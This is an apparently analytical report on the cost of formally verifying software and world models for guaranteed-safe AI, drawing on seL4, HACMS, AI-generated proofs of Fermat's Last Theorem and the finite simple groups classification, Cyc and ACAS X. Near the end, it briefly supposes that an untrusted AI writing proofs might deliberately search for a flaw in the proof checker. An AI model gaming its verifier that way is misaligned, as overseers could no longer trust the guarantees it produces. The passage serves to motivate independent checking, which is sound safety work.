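The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether engineers could use such proofs in whole vehicles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it in three 18-month phases. It ended in April 2017, according to *SMACCM*, the Trustworthy Systems group's page about its part in the programme.

Separate teams worked on aircraft and ground vehicles. The aerospace company Rockwell Collins led the aircraft team under a four-and-a-half-year contract. According to Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for UAV cyber security programme*, the partners included Boeing, the software company Galois and NICTA, the Australian research organisation where seL4 began. The team developed its methods on a small quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

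A "Red Team" of professional attackers first tested the original vehicles. They took control of the quadcopter in flight and broke into the helicopter's software within an hour.

The aircraft team then replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They finished this first version in 16 months. That is about 5,000 lines a month, compared with about 150 for seL4, although the size of the teams also affects such rates. Most of the new code had a much weaker guarantee than seL4. Galois created a programming language, Ivory, that prevents common memory errors, and the team rewrote the flight software in it. They then proved three properties of the whole system:

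- It is free of memory errors.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or comes from an unauthorised sender.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

These are the properties that matter for keeping attackers out, and limiting the proofs to them made the work feasible. They do not show that the quadcopter flies well.

The helicopter had more existing software. Its mission computer, which communicates with the ground, ran 87,000 lines of C++ code. The flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C, which grew to about 40,000 when Boeing moved the program to a new operating system. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe how the team replaced it piece by piece:

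| Phase | Change to the helicopter's software |
|---|---|
| 1 | seL4 ran underneath the existing mission software |
| 2 | The team rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added checks on who may give commands |
| 3 | The team rewrote the outer control loop and the input and output code of the flight computer |

By the end, the new software made up all of the quadcopter's software and most of the helicopter's, according to Cofer and colleagues. Here "all" means software covered by the team's methods as a whole, not all of which had a proof. The quadcopter's camera program ran on ordinary Linux inside a sealed compartment. The helicopter's flight computer used an unproven commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified.

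The Red Team had six weeks to attack each new version, with full access to the source code. In the second phase, they also had complete control of the compartment running Linux. They could destroy the camera program but could not reach anything else. DARPA repeated the attack while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it handled. The attackers found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. The tests excluded attacks on hardware and attacks that needed physical access to the quadcopter, and no software can stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

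HACMS partly answers the objection that guaranteed-safe AI would require a proof for every computer the AI might interact with. Engineers can leave some parts of a system unverified if a verified kernel keeps the parts separate, but this works only for properties that isolation can guarantee. A grid controller that sent a harmful but valid command would still satisfy every property the team proved for the quadcopter.

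Fisher and colleagues also point to a shortage of staff, citing a 2006 study that estimated there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods in the world. They advise against verifying existing code, although electricity grids and hospitals run a great deal of it. Developers who know they will have to prove a program correct can make choices that simplify the proof, whereas someone verifying old code must first work out what its original developers intended.

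### What predicts the length of a proof

The amount of proof a program needs depends on what its owner wants to prove about it. Heiser's 2025 post illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. An engineer could prove only that the output is in order and has the right length, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. If the engineer also proved that every number in the output comes from the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A full specification also requires each number to appear equally often in both lists. The proof gets longer with each added requirement, even though the code stays the same.

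The seL4 group therefore looked for a better predictor of verification effort than code length. Klein and colleagues (2017) summarise three studies that connect the code to that effort.

The first study compared the kernel's code with its specifications, one system call at a time. Code length was roughly proportional to specification length. The researchers also used the user manual to calculate a standard measure of how much a program does, but this measure predicted code length poorly.

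The second study, Staples and colleagues' *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared the length of a piece of work with the weeks spent on it, using the project's version history and the engineers' own reports of their time. Length accounted for about 91% of the variation in effort across nine projects and 93% across 24 individual contributions. The nine projects were not independent, because they were six parts of the seL4 proof and three specifications. The number of lines people produced per week also differed considerably between the two comparisons.

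The third study, *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), produced the square law. It measured the size of each statement by the number of different definitions it used, and the length of its proof by all the lines needed to prove it. The data covered about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other large projects in a public archive. In each of the six, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size.

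The law makes intuitive sense because an engineer proving that a program preserves a property has to consider every piece of data that could affect that property and every piece of code that could change that data. If the data and code both double, the number of combinations quadruples.

The pattern is much weaker as a forecasting tool. In most of the six projects, it was clear only after the researchers removed definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. Klein and colleagues think an experienced engineer could spot many of these in advance, but nobody can be sure which definitions a proof will need before writing it. The multiplier also varied widely between projects, so a team starting a new one would know the shape of the curve but not its height.

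The law also fails to describe most formal proofs. Other researchers examined about 200 articles in the same public archive and found that it fitted only about 50 of them well, although software proofs were prominent among the best fits. The length of a statement is not a general measure of how hard it is to prove, since some famous one-line theorems took centuries to prove.

Most of the evidence comes from one kernel, one proof assistant and one group of researchers. The law also describes individual statements within a project, and the studies did not test whether whole projects follow it. The sizes in Heiser's post allow a rough check. This table starts from seL4 and applies the square law to the length of each system's specification:

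| System | Method | Lines of specification | Lines of proof predicted from seL4 | Actual lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Mainly by hand | 4,900 | – | 165,000 |
| SeKVM | Mainly by hand | 1,700 | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| CertiKOS | Mainly by hand | 1,400 | 13,000 | 95,000 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 3,500 | 84,000 | 33,000 |
| Unnamed system 1 | Solver | 600 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Unnamed system 2 | Solver | 2,300 | 36,000 | 11,000 |

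The prediction is close for SeKVM, which also runs virtual machines, but too low by a factor of seven for CertiKOS. Solvers reduced the amount of handwritten proof in the two larger systems that used them. The table is consistent with a square law but cannot establish one, because it covers so few cases and different teams counted lines in different languages.

*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) offers a method for planning proof projects without data from similar projects, but its evaluation used a single kernel. Anyone estimating the cost of a much larger proof still has to extrapolate well beyond the evidence.

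### From one kernel to a million lines

The proofs about seL4 cover 7,500 lines of C, so a million lines would be 133 times as much code. If effort grows in proportion to size, it rises by the same factor. If it grows with the square of size, it rises by a factor of about 17,800, assuming the specification grows in step with the code.

| Starting figure for seL4 | Person-years for a million lines, in proportion | Person-years under a square law |
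|---|---|---|
| 25 person-years for the whole project | 3,300 | 444,000 |
| 11 person-years for the kernel's own proofs | 1,500 | 196,000 |
| 6 person-years estimated for a repeat | 800 | 107,000 |

The middle row is the fairest starting point, because the first row counts the work of building the tools again for every 7,500 lines and the last relies on an estimate that nobody had tested. If effort grows with the square of program size, the middle row's figure implies 5,000 experts working for 39 years. Whether effort is proportional to size or to its square therefore matters far more than which starting figure is used. CertiKOS's rate of 2,000 lines per person-year would give 500 person-years if effort is proportional to size, broadly in line with the other proportional estimates.

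Dividing a system into modules can remove most of the extra effort that the square law predicts. If verification effort is proportional to S², where S is the size of the specification, then each of k equal, independent modules takes effort proportional to (S/k)², and all k together take S²/k. For 133 modules the size of seL4, this gives about 1,500 person-years, the same as the proportional estimate. Using the proportional estimate therefore amounts to assuming that the program divides into 133 equal, independent modules and that joining them takes no effort.

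With 1,333 smaller modules of 750 lines each, the formula's estimate falls to only about 150 person-years. This is too optimistic, as microkerneldude acknowledges. Each module needs a specification of its connections to the others, and someone must prove that the modules together meet the specification of the whole. If the extra detail made every specification 50% longer, the work on the modules would increase by a factor of 2.25, from 1,500 to 3,300 person-years in the case with 133 modules. Very small programs also require some fixed effort, which may be why the smallest system in Heiser's data has twice as much proof as the square law predicts.

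How far a system can be divided depends on what it does. A compiler splits easily into stages, but in the seL4 kernel almost everything is connected to everything else, and Heiser doubts that anyone could divide it. However, seL4 makes the software that runs on it easier to divide, because it keeps programs isolated from one another, as the HACMS team showed with the helicopter.

An AI system that controls an electricity grid may be more like the kernel than the compiler, because a safety claim about the grid depends on many definitions in the world model, and a disturbance in one region can affect the frequency everywhere. To prove each region safe separately, engineers would need to find tight enough limits on what passes between regions.

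ARIA's £59 million would pay for about 240 to 390 researcher-years if all of it went on staff. At 11 person-years per 7,500 lines, that is enough to verify about 160,000 to 270,000 lines of code in separate modules the size of seL4. If effort grows with the square of program size, it is enough to verify a single interconnected program of only 35,000 to 45,000 lines. Verifying a million lines would cost four to six times the £59 million if they were in separate modules, and 500 to 800 times if they were interconnected.

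ARIA's cybersecurity awards cost about £800,000 per person-year, including computing. At that price and the seL4 team's speed, the same budget would verify only about 50,000 lines of code in separate modules. To get more verified code than it would by spending the whole budget on staff, ARIA needs AI to make each person at least three to five times as productive as seL4's engineers were.

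## Recorded effort on proofs and verified software written by AI

In 2026, AI agents finished two formal proofs of theorems in pure mathematics, about 80 and 260 times as long as seL4's proof. One took 11 days and the other 24. Records of AI's work are unusually detailed in pure mathematics. For software, benchmarks measure how often AI can write and verify a small program, but not what a whole verified system costs.

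### Two large proofs by people

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid once used to stack cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It relied so heavily on computer calculations that the twelve referees gave up before certifying all of it. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, and its members finished in 2014.

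Hales (2024) estimates in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the project took 20 person-years and produced about half a million lines, or about 25,000 lines per person-year. The rate for the proofs specific to seL4 was about 15,000.

Flyspeck's forecasts can also be compared with the outcome. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) repeated an estimate of about twenty person-years, which matches the final figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final figure is also an estimate and nobody seems to have kept timesheets. Hales wrote in January 2008 that the text part of the proof was "no more than 6-8 work-years from completion", and he expected the computer code to take "the next few years" (message reproduced in the mailing-list post *Hersh on Flyspeck*). Both parts were complete about six years later.

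*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) lists 22 authors, but twenty person-years over eleven years averages fewer than two full-time people. Major work on the text began only in 2008, when a grant arrived. The finishing date therefore depended at least as much on staffing as on the amount of work.

It also depended on new mathematics. Hales spent most of his time on the project rewriting the argument to make it easier to formalise. At one stage the text approached 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 another mathematician, Christian Marchal, found a better way to divide up the space around the balls, which no earlier forecast could have allowed for. The final text came to about 300 pages.

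The odd order theorem states that every finite group with an odd number of members breaks down into pieces of the simplest kind. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, 2013) describes a proof in Coq that took fifteen people six years. That would be 90 person-years if all of them had worked on it full-time, but the real figure is probably much lower.

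Gonthier and colleagues wrote more than 150,000 lines. The two books they followed have about 250 pages of mathematics, which became 40,000 lines of proof, or 160 lines per page. Almost 80% of the total was background theory, such as linear algebra, that other projects could reuse. They found that getting these libraries right took more time than anything else. The seL4 team had a similar experience with its tools.

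### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, at Imperial College London, has funding from October 2024 to September 2029 to formalise a proof in Lean. The project's goal for those five years was only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

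Anthropic ran dozens of its Claude agents on the whole theorem from 7 to 17 August 2026. The agents proved it from the axioms of mathematics, using 29,511 intermediate theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. About 2.5 million of those lines are software-generated boilerplate.

People did very little during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, describes "a small team" that started the agents and wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to work on next.

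Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of every statement in the project and of which statements depend on which others. The work went as follows:

- An agent writes a statement that would help to prove a larger one, and posts it on the map.
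- Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written.
- An agent proves it, assuming the smaller statements below it on the map, and Lean checks the proof.
- When agents have proved everything below the final theorem, the theorem itself is proved.

This division matters for guaranteed-safe AI because it lets many agents work on one proof in parallel, even though no agent can process 13 million lines at once.

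The run produced about six billion output tokens, using an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to its Claude Fable 5.1. *Building Long-Horizon AI Agents With Claude Fable 5*, a guide from the software consultancy Lushbinary, lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens and $10 per million input tokens. At that price the output would have cost about $300,000, or $10 per theorem. The agents also read files, instructions and each other's work. If they read ten tokens for every token they wrote, the input would have added $600,000 before any discounts.

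The agents reused little formal work apart from Mathlib, Lean's community mathematics library, which is less than a fifth as long as their proof. They adapted 106 of the proof's 60,474 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formal proof of a special case. They relied much more on ordinary mathematics, following an argument that Wiles and others had published and experts had studied for thirty years. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web, but he also called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement".

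Smaller projects need far less computing. Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles covering roughly 15,000 pages. The odd order theorem is part of their work.

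A team led from Tsinghua University formalised the odd order theorem and three further parts of the classification of finite simple groups between 22 January and 2 August 2026. Han (2026) names six team members in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a China Science Daily report. The team's AI system, FormaTheoria, worked from 15 books and papers totalling 1,037 pages, produced 994,000 lines of code and passed doubtful cases to people. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast.

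Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the entire classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, 2026) lists 4 core contributors and 27 others. If all 31 had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have put in about two person-years. The agents started with a blueprint that drew on 139 papers and books and divided the work into 108 milestones. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom's system split these into about 380 tasks. Any time people spent on the blueprint before the 24 days would add to the two person-years.

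Most of the errors in the published argument were minor, but Axiom also found 34 departures from the published record that were more serious. The largest was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a step from 1986 fails for one group, according to Huxiu. Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, worked with Axiom's system to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. The project therefore needed specialists who could judge a repair, even though it had fifty years of published mathematics to follow.

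| Project | Named contributors | Time | Lines of proof | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | 15 | 6 years | 150,000 | Under 90 person-years |
| Flyspeck | 22 | 11 years | 500,000 | About 20 person-years |
| FormaTheoria, four theorems | 6 | 6 months | 994,000 | At most about 3 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | "A small team" | 11 days | 13 million | Unknown, but small |
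| Classification | 31 | 24 days | 43.1 million | At most about 2 person-years during the run |

### Forecasts that were too long

These projects also show that estimates based on human work can quickly become outdated. In Han's report, published on 3 September 2026, FormaTheoria researcher Zhou Yuan said that a complete formal proof of the classification was still an enormous distance away. Axiom announced such a proof less than eight weeks later.

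The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also overestimated how long their own work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent completed a step in two hours and sixteen minutes that another had expected to take weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

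At least one error was in the other direction. An agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem that the project expected to take months. The agents also finished that theorem within the eleven days, but a missed dependency can ruin an estimate whether people or AI do the work. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate of 3 to 15 years for guaranteed-safe AI predates all of these results, and the part that covers writing proofs is probably too long.

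### How well AI verifies software

A formal proof of a mathematical theorem has to be deep, because each step may depend on decades of theory. Proofs about software tend to be shallower but have many more cases and definitions, so an AI system that is good at one kind may be less good at the other.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI systems can write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, including Dafny, which the Ironclad project also used, and Verus, which is used to verify Rust programs.

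| Language | Specifications | Success rate, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues used general language models with no extra training for the task. Adding a plain-English description of each program made no significant difference. On pure verification in Dafny, which is an easier task, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

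Part of the gap between the languages comes from how much of the proof work they automate. Verus, like Dafny, passes many proof steps to an automatic solver. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, explains the trade-off. Solvers handle only questions in a simple logical language, but they are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day on the security settings of its cloud storage. Lean can express almost any mathematics, but a person or an AI system has to supply more of the steps. The three sets also contain different problems, so the scores do not measure the effect of the language alone.

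The success rates predate the far stronger models of late 2026. The tasks are a more lasting limitation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that they are small and self-contained, whereas real verified software requires long chains of reasoning that depend on existing libraries.

A newer benchmark takes its tasks from curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library that developers use in real products. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, announced a talk on this benchmark by Theodore Ehrenborg, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark. People checked each specification by hand, and some of the functions take a human expert days to verify. In early tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 existing proofs in Lean (26%).

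GPT-5-mini was a small, cheap model even when Ehrenborg tested it, so its score is best treated as a minimum. Suppose each of the 65 proofs would take an expert two days, or 130 days in total. If AI did 17 of them, the expert would still need 96 days. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the proofs AI can do are likely to be the easier ones. A verified library needs all of its proofs, so AI greatly reduces the expert time required only when its success rate is close to 100%, or when its failed attempts leave something useful for people to finish.

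The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem proved every statement the proof needed. They could retry after each failure, split a hard statement into easier ones, or find another route. A single benchmark score doesn't measure these methods, which should also help with software. They will help less when the specification is fixed and the code is old, because agents have fewer ways around a difficulty.

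### The price of a line

Anthropic's figures are detailed enough for a rough comparison with seL4. The original seL4 project cost $362 for each of its 8,700 lines of code, or about $139,000 per person-year, so the 11 person-years spent on the kernel's own correctness proofs cost about $1.5 million. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the figures below assume that the "small team" was five people who worked eight hours a day during the 11-day run and two more days of checking.

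| | seL4's own correctness proofs | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the proof | People | AI agents |
| Lines of proof | 165,000 | 13 million |
| Cost included | $1.5 million of labour | $300,000 of output tokens |
| Cost per thousand lines of proof | $9,300 | $23 |
| Human time per thousand lines of proof | 100 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Guarantee | The C code follows a 4,900-line specification if the hardware behaves as the model describes | A one-line statement about whole numbers is true |

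The $23 is too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out the input tokens, which would raise it to $69 at ten input tokens per output token.

AI also writes longer proofs than people do. Gonthier and colleagues wrote 160 lines per page of mathematics, or 600 including all their background theory. FormaTheoria wrote about 960 lines per page and Axiom's agents about 2,900. An AI system may therefore use between 1.6 and 18 times as many lines for the same mathematics. With both corrections, work that would take people a thousand lines might cost between $37 and $1,240 when done by AI. Even the higher figure is less than a seventh of the seL4 team's $9,300.

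The seL4 proofs have about 19 lines for each line of C. If AI could prove properties of software as easily as it proves mathematics, the proof would cost $0.70 to $24 per line of code, compared with $176 for seL4. Verifying a million lines in separate modules would then cost at most about $24 million in computing, which ARIA's £59 million could cover. Judging by the records from mathematics, AI could easily achieve the three- to fivefold gain in productivity that ARIA needs, at least for writing proofs.

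If the square law holds, verifying the same million lines as one interconnected program would cost roughly $3 billion at the higher price. System design would then affect the cost more than the choice between human and AI provers.

All of these figures assume that software proofs are no harder for AI than mathematical ones. The benchmark scores are old, but they give some reason to doubt this. There is also reason to expect software proofs to be easier, since a typical step in a proof about a kernel requires much less theory than a step in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

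### Costs outside the price

The six billion tokens cover only the successful run. Earlier attempts, which are not counted, contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof. Companies also have much more reason to announce that their agents proved a famous theorem than that they failed to, so the published projects make AI look more reliable than it is.

The recorded time excludes earlier work on tools. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, credits Peng and three colleagues with building the Prove2Me platform, without which the agents had failed. A team that uses the platform today would not have to repeat this work. But a team working on guaranteed-safe AI might need a different platform, since its world models and specifications will keep changing while the agents work.

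The computing cost is uncertain too. Anthropic owns the model, which was not on sale, and the list price of a similar model may be well above or below what the run cost the company. Neither figure shows what a fair share of the model's training cost would be. Anthropic and other AI companies also give some researchers free or discounted access, so the bills academic projects report may be lower than what a grid company would pay.

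Maintaining a proof written by AI may be expensive. When Anthropic upgraded Lean, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 files (19% of the total) needed individual repair. A full rebuild takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. AI can do most of this work, and the computing for a rebuild costs little compared with the original run. The cost would matter more to a grid operator who had to renew a guarantee every week.

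The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is also hard to reuse. About two in five theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and many famous results appear only in the restricted form that this proof needed. Gonthier and colleagues spent most of their effort on libraries for other people to use, but Anthropic's agents had no instructions to do the same. Proofs like this one would not provide the savings from reuse that Dalrymple and colleagues expect, although that may not matter much if each new proof is cheap enough. Buzzard, however, thinks such proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

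Finally, the proof checker itself needs checking. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* revealed a bug that made Lean display a very short, invalid proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had reduced this kind of risk by running its proof through nanoda, a separate program that applies Lean's rules independently.

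The risk is greater for guaranteed-safe AI than for mathematics, because most plans let an untrusted AI write the proof. An AI searching through billions of possible steps might find a flaw in the checker, either by accident or by deliberately looking for one. Flyspeck's auditors worked on a similar assumption, and one of them, Mark Adams, advised reviewers to assume that whoever wrote the proof was malicious. Adding a second checker costs little compared with producing the proof.

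### Proofs with agreed statements

Mathematicians agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem centuries ago, and it fits on one line, so Anthropic could confirm that its agents had proved the right theorem by comparing that line with the version in Mathlib. Checking the statement of the Kepler conjecture took more care. Hales and colleagues rewrote it without difficult concepts such as measure, so that readers could understand it, and added a list of basic facts to show that the definitions were the usual ones. They considered the project's weakest point to be a single statement that they had translated by hand from one proof assistant to another.

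A software specification is much longer and has no agreed original to compare it with. The vericoding benchmark counts any program that meets the provided specification as a success, even if the specification would also accept a useless program. People checked the curve25519-dalek specifications by hand to prevent this.

The Fermat run shows why mistakes in the final specification are more dangerous than mistakes in intermediate statements. The agents wrote many intermediate statements that turned out to be false. On the last day, one agent reviewed and approved a lemma, and another then found a counterexample. Such errors waste time but cannot damage the result, because a false statement cannot be proved in Lean. A final specification that is too weak can be proved, and more easily than the right one, so agents would finish sooner without any failed proof to reveal the mistake.

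The projects therefore strongly support one part of the automation assumption. AI can now divide an enormous proof into pieces, write the statements that connect them and prove them all, with very little human labour. It can do this for published arguments and sometimes for new ones. Axiom's system helped to prove a missing theorem, and Anthropic notes that AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem, produced new mathematics. Proving that a grid controller is safe would require new arguments, because there is no published proof to work from.

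None of these projects required anyone to work out how a physical system behaves, and each began after people had decided what to prove. The results suggest that AI could do nearly all of the proving, but they provide no evidence about how far it could reduce the work of modelling, specification and review. ARIA's cybersecurity projects should provide better evidence about software specifications by November 2027.

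## The cost of modelling the world and certifying a deployment

Records of finished proofs cover little of the other work a grid controller would need. Someone has to model the grid and specify what counts as safe, then persuade operators and regulators that the model and the specification are right.

Three efforts give some idea of what it costs to model the world and certify a deployment: an attempt to write down common sense in logic, a proof about aircraft avoiding collisions, and the computer models that climate scientists use.

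### Forty years of common sense

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a database that states everyday knowledge in formal logic. His staff read ordinary sentences and looked for facts that the writer had expected readers to know. For example, in "The horse entered the barn while its head was wet", readers know that the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff wrote each fact in logic, made it as general as they could and checked it by hand.

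The Cyc project took 2,000 person-years over four decades, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). An essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the cost at $200 million and the result at about 30 million assertions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot easily check the database's size because it is proprietary.

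| Date | Rules or assertions | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 forecast | 250,000 | 350 |
| 1995 | About 1 million | 100 |
| 2023 | Tens of millions | 2,000 |

Lenat forecast that Cyc would take 350 person-years, according to the IT History Society, though another account of the forecast gives at least 1,000 and probably twice that. By 1995, Cyc had four times as many rules as he had forecast, after less than a third of the 350 person-years (Lenat 1995, *CYC*), and it was still far from finished. His staff had worked faster than he expected, but he had badly underestimated how many rules Cyc would need. Forecasts for guaranteed-safe AI could go wrong in the same way, since nobody has estimated the length of the world model.

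Cyc's staff kept the total from being far larger by generalising. It would have taken about a hundred million separate rules to distinguish each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from every other, such as a moose from a mouse. The staff instead used one rule based on the standard biological classification.

Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, had 54 employees in 2005, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). When it tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer.

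Even after all this work, Cyc's rules could not support a safety guarantee, because most of them are true only by default. From the rules that people love their children and smile when they are happy, Cyc can conclude that a parent watching a child's first steps is smiling. That is a strong argument but not a proof, because some parents are exceptions.

Cyc's expressive language also made general-purpose theorem proving impractical. Its all-purpose prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off about ten years before Lenat and Marcus's paper. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised programs that each handle one kind of problem quickly. A modern AI prover would search better and could be given more time than Cyc, which had to answer in seconds. Still, a modelling language that can express almost anything may make each proof require more computation.

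New uses of Cyc also needed more modelling. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that after three decades of work, Cyc's staff still interviewed experts and read a customer's documents before each application.

### Two aircraft and one safety rule

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a much narrower case, and its developers did get a proof. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development. When another aircraft comes too close, the system gives the pilot an instruction such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". It chooses each instruction using a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised to make collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots too often.

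Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked that table. Their safety specification fits in a sentence: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Their world model needed more assumptions:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed.
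- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to follow an instruction within five seconds, and accelerates up or down at a quarter of the strength of gravity or more.
- The sensors measure every position and speed perfectly.

From this model they worked out a "safe region" for each instruction, the positions from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a collision. They proved the regions correct and then compared them with the table at 648.6 billion points, assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react. At 97.7% of the points, either the table's choice was safe or no instruction could have been proved safe. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different instruction would have been provably safe.

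In one of these cases, two aircraft would have crossed safely in altitude, but the system told the pilot to stop climbing, which led to a near collision about 20 seconds later. An error in how the table estimated timing caused this, and the developers began to correct it. Other cases may be false alarms, because the model assumes that a pilot follows one instruction forever, whereas the real system can change its advice.

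*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work. That is less than one person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's own proofs. The figure excludes the time spent choosing the assumptions, running the comparison and discussing the results with the system's developers.

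Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated an encounter as a game in which the intruder may do anything within set limits, and proved that the pilot always has a winning strategy. The number of steps in each proof script gives a rough idea of the manual effort:

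| Instructions in the model | Steps if the intruder flies straight | Steps if the intruder can change its vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| One, followed forever | 163 | 196 |
| One, followed for a limited time | 540 | 724 |
| One for a limited time, then another | 3,402 | 2,782 |

Allowing for an unpredictable intruder added only 20% to 34% to the number of proof steps in the simpler models. In the most complex model, the proof took fewer steps with the unpredictable intruder than without, because the team had learned from the earlier proof. Allowing a second instruction multiplied the steps by 14 to 21. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that step counts depend partly on style, but the pattern is encouraging for anyone who wants to put limits on unpredictable behaviour instead of predicting it. However, a grid controller makes a long series of decisions, and allowing more than one decision is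 what raised the step count most in these proofs.

The guarantee also holds only if the pilot's aircraft can accelerate up or down harder than the intruder. Otherwise, no strategy can ensure safety.

### A simulator of the climate

Climate models show what it costs to describe a large physical system when much of the science is still unknown. *What's the pricetag on a global climate model* (Easterbrook, 2010) starts with a typical laboratory of 200 people working for 20 years, which comes to 4,000 person-years and about $1.4 billion with computing. Experts at a Paris climate institute told Easterbrook that only about a quarter of such work goes into the model itself, which reduces the estimate to 1,000 person-years and $350 million. These are informal estimates, since nobody can cleanly separate building a model from the research behind it.

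Dalrymple's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider implies spending $4 billion to $6 billion, enough for 11 to 17 climate models at $350 million each. ARIA's £59 million, if spent entirely on staff, would cover between a quarter and two-fifths of the 1,000 person-years needed for one climate model.

Rebuilding a known model should be much cheaper. Easterbrook guessed that ten people could do it in five years (50 person-years) using existing science. On those numbers, about 95% of the original effort went into learning what to write. But the rebuilt model would be five years out of date when finished, so he doubted anyone could replace a leading model for much less than it had cost to develop. A German institute had already spent eight years on a new model, with a team that grew from two people to about a dozen, and was still far from done.

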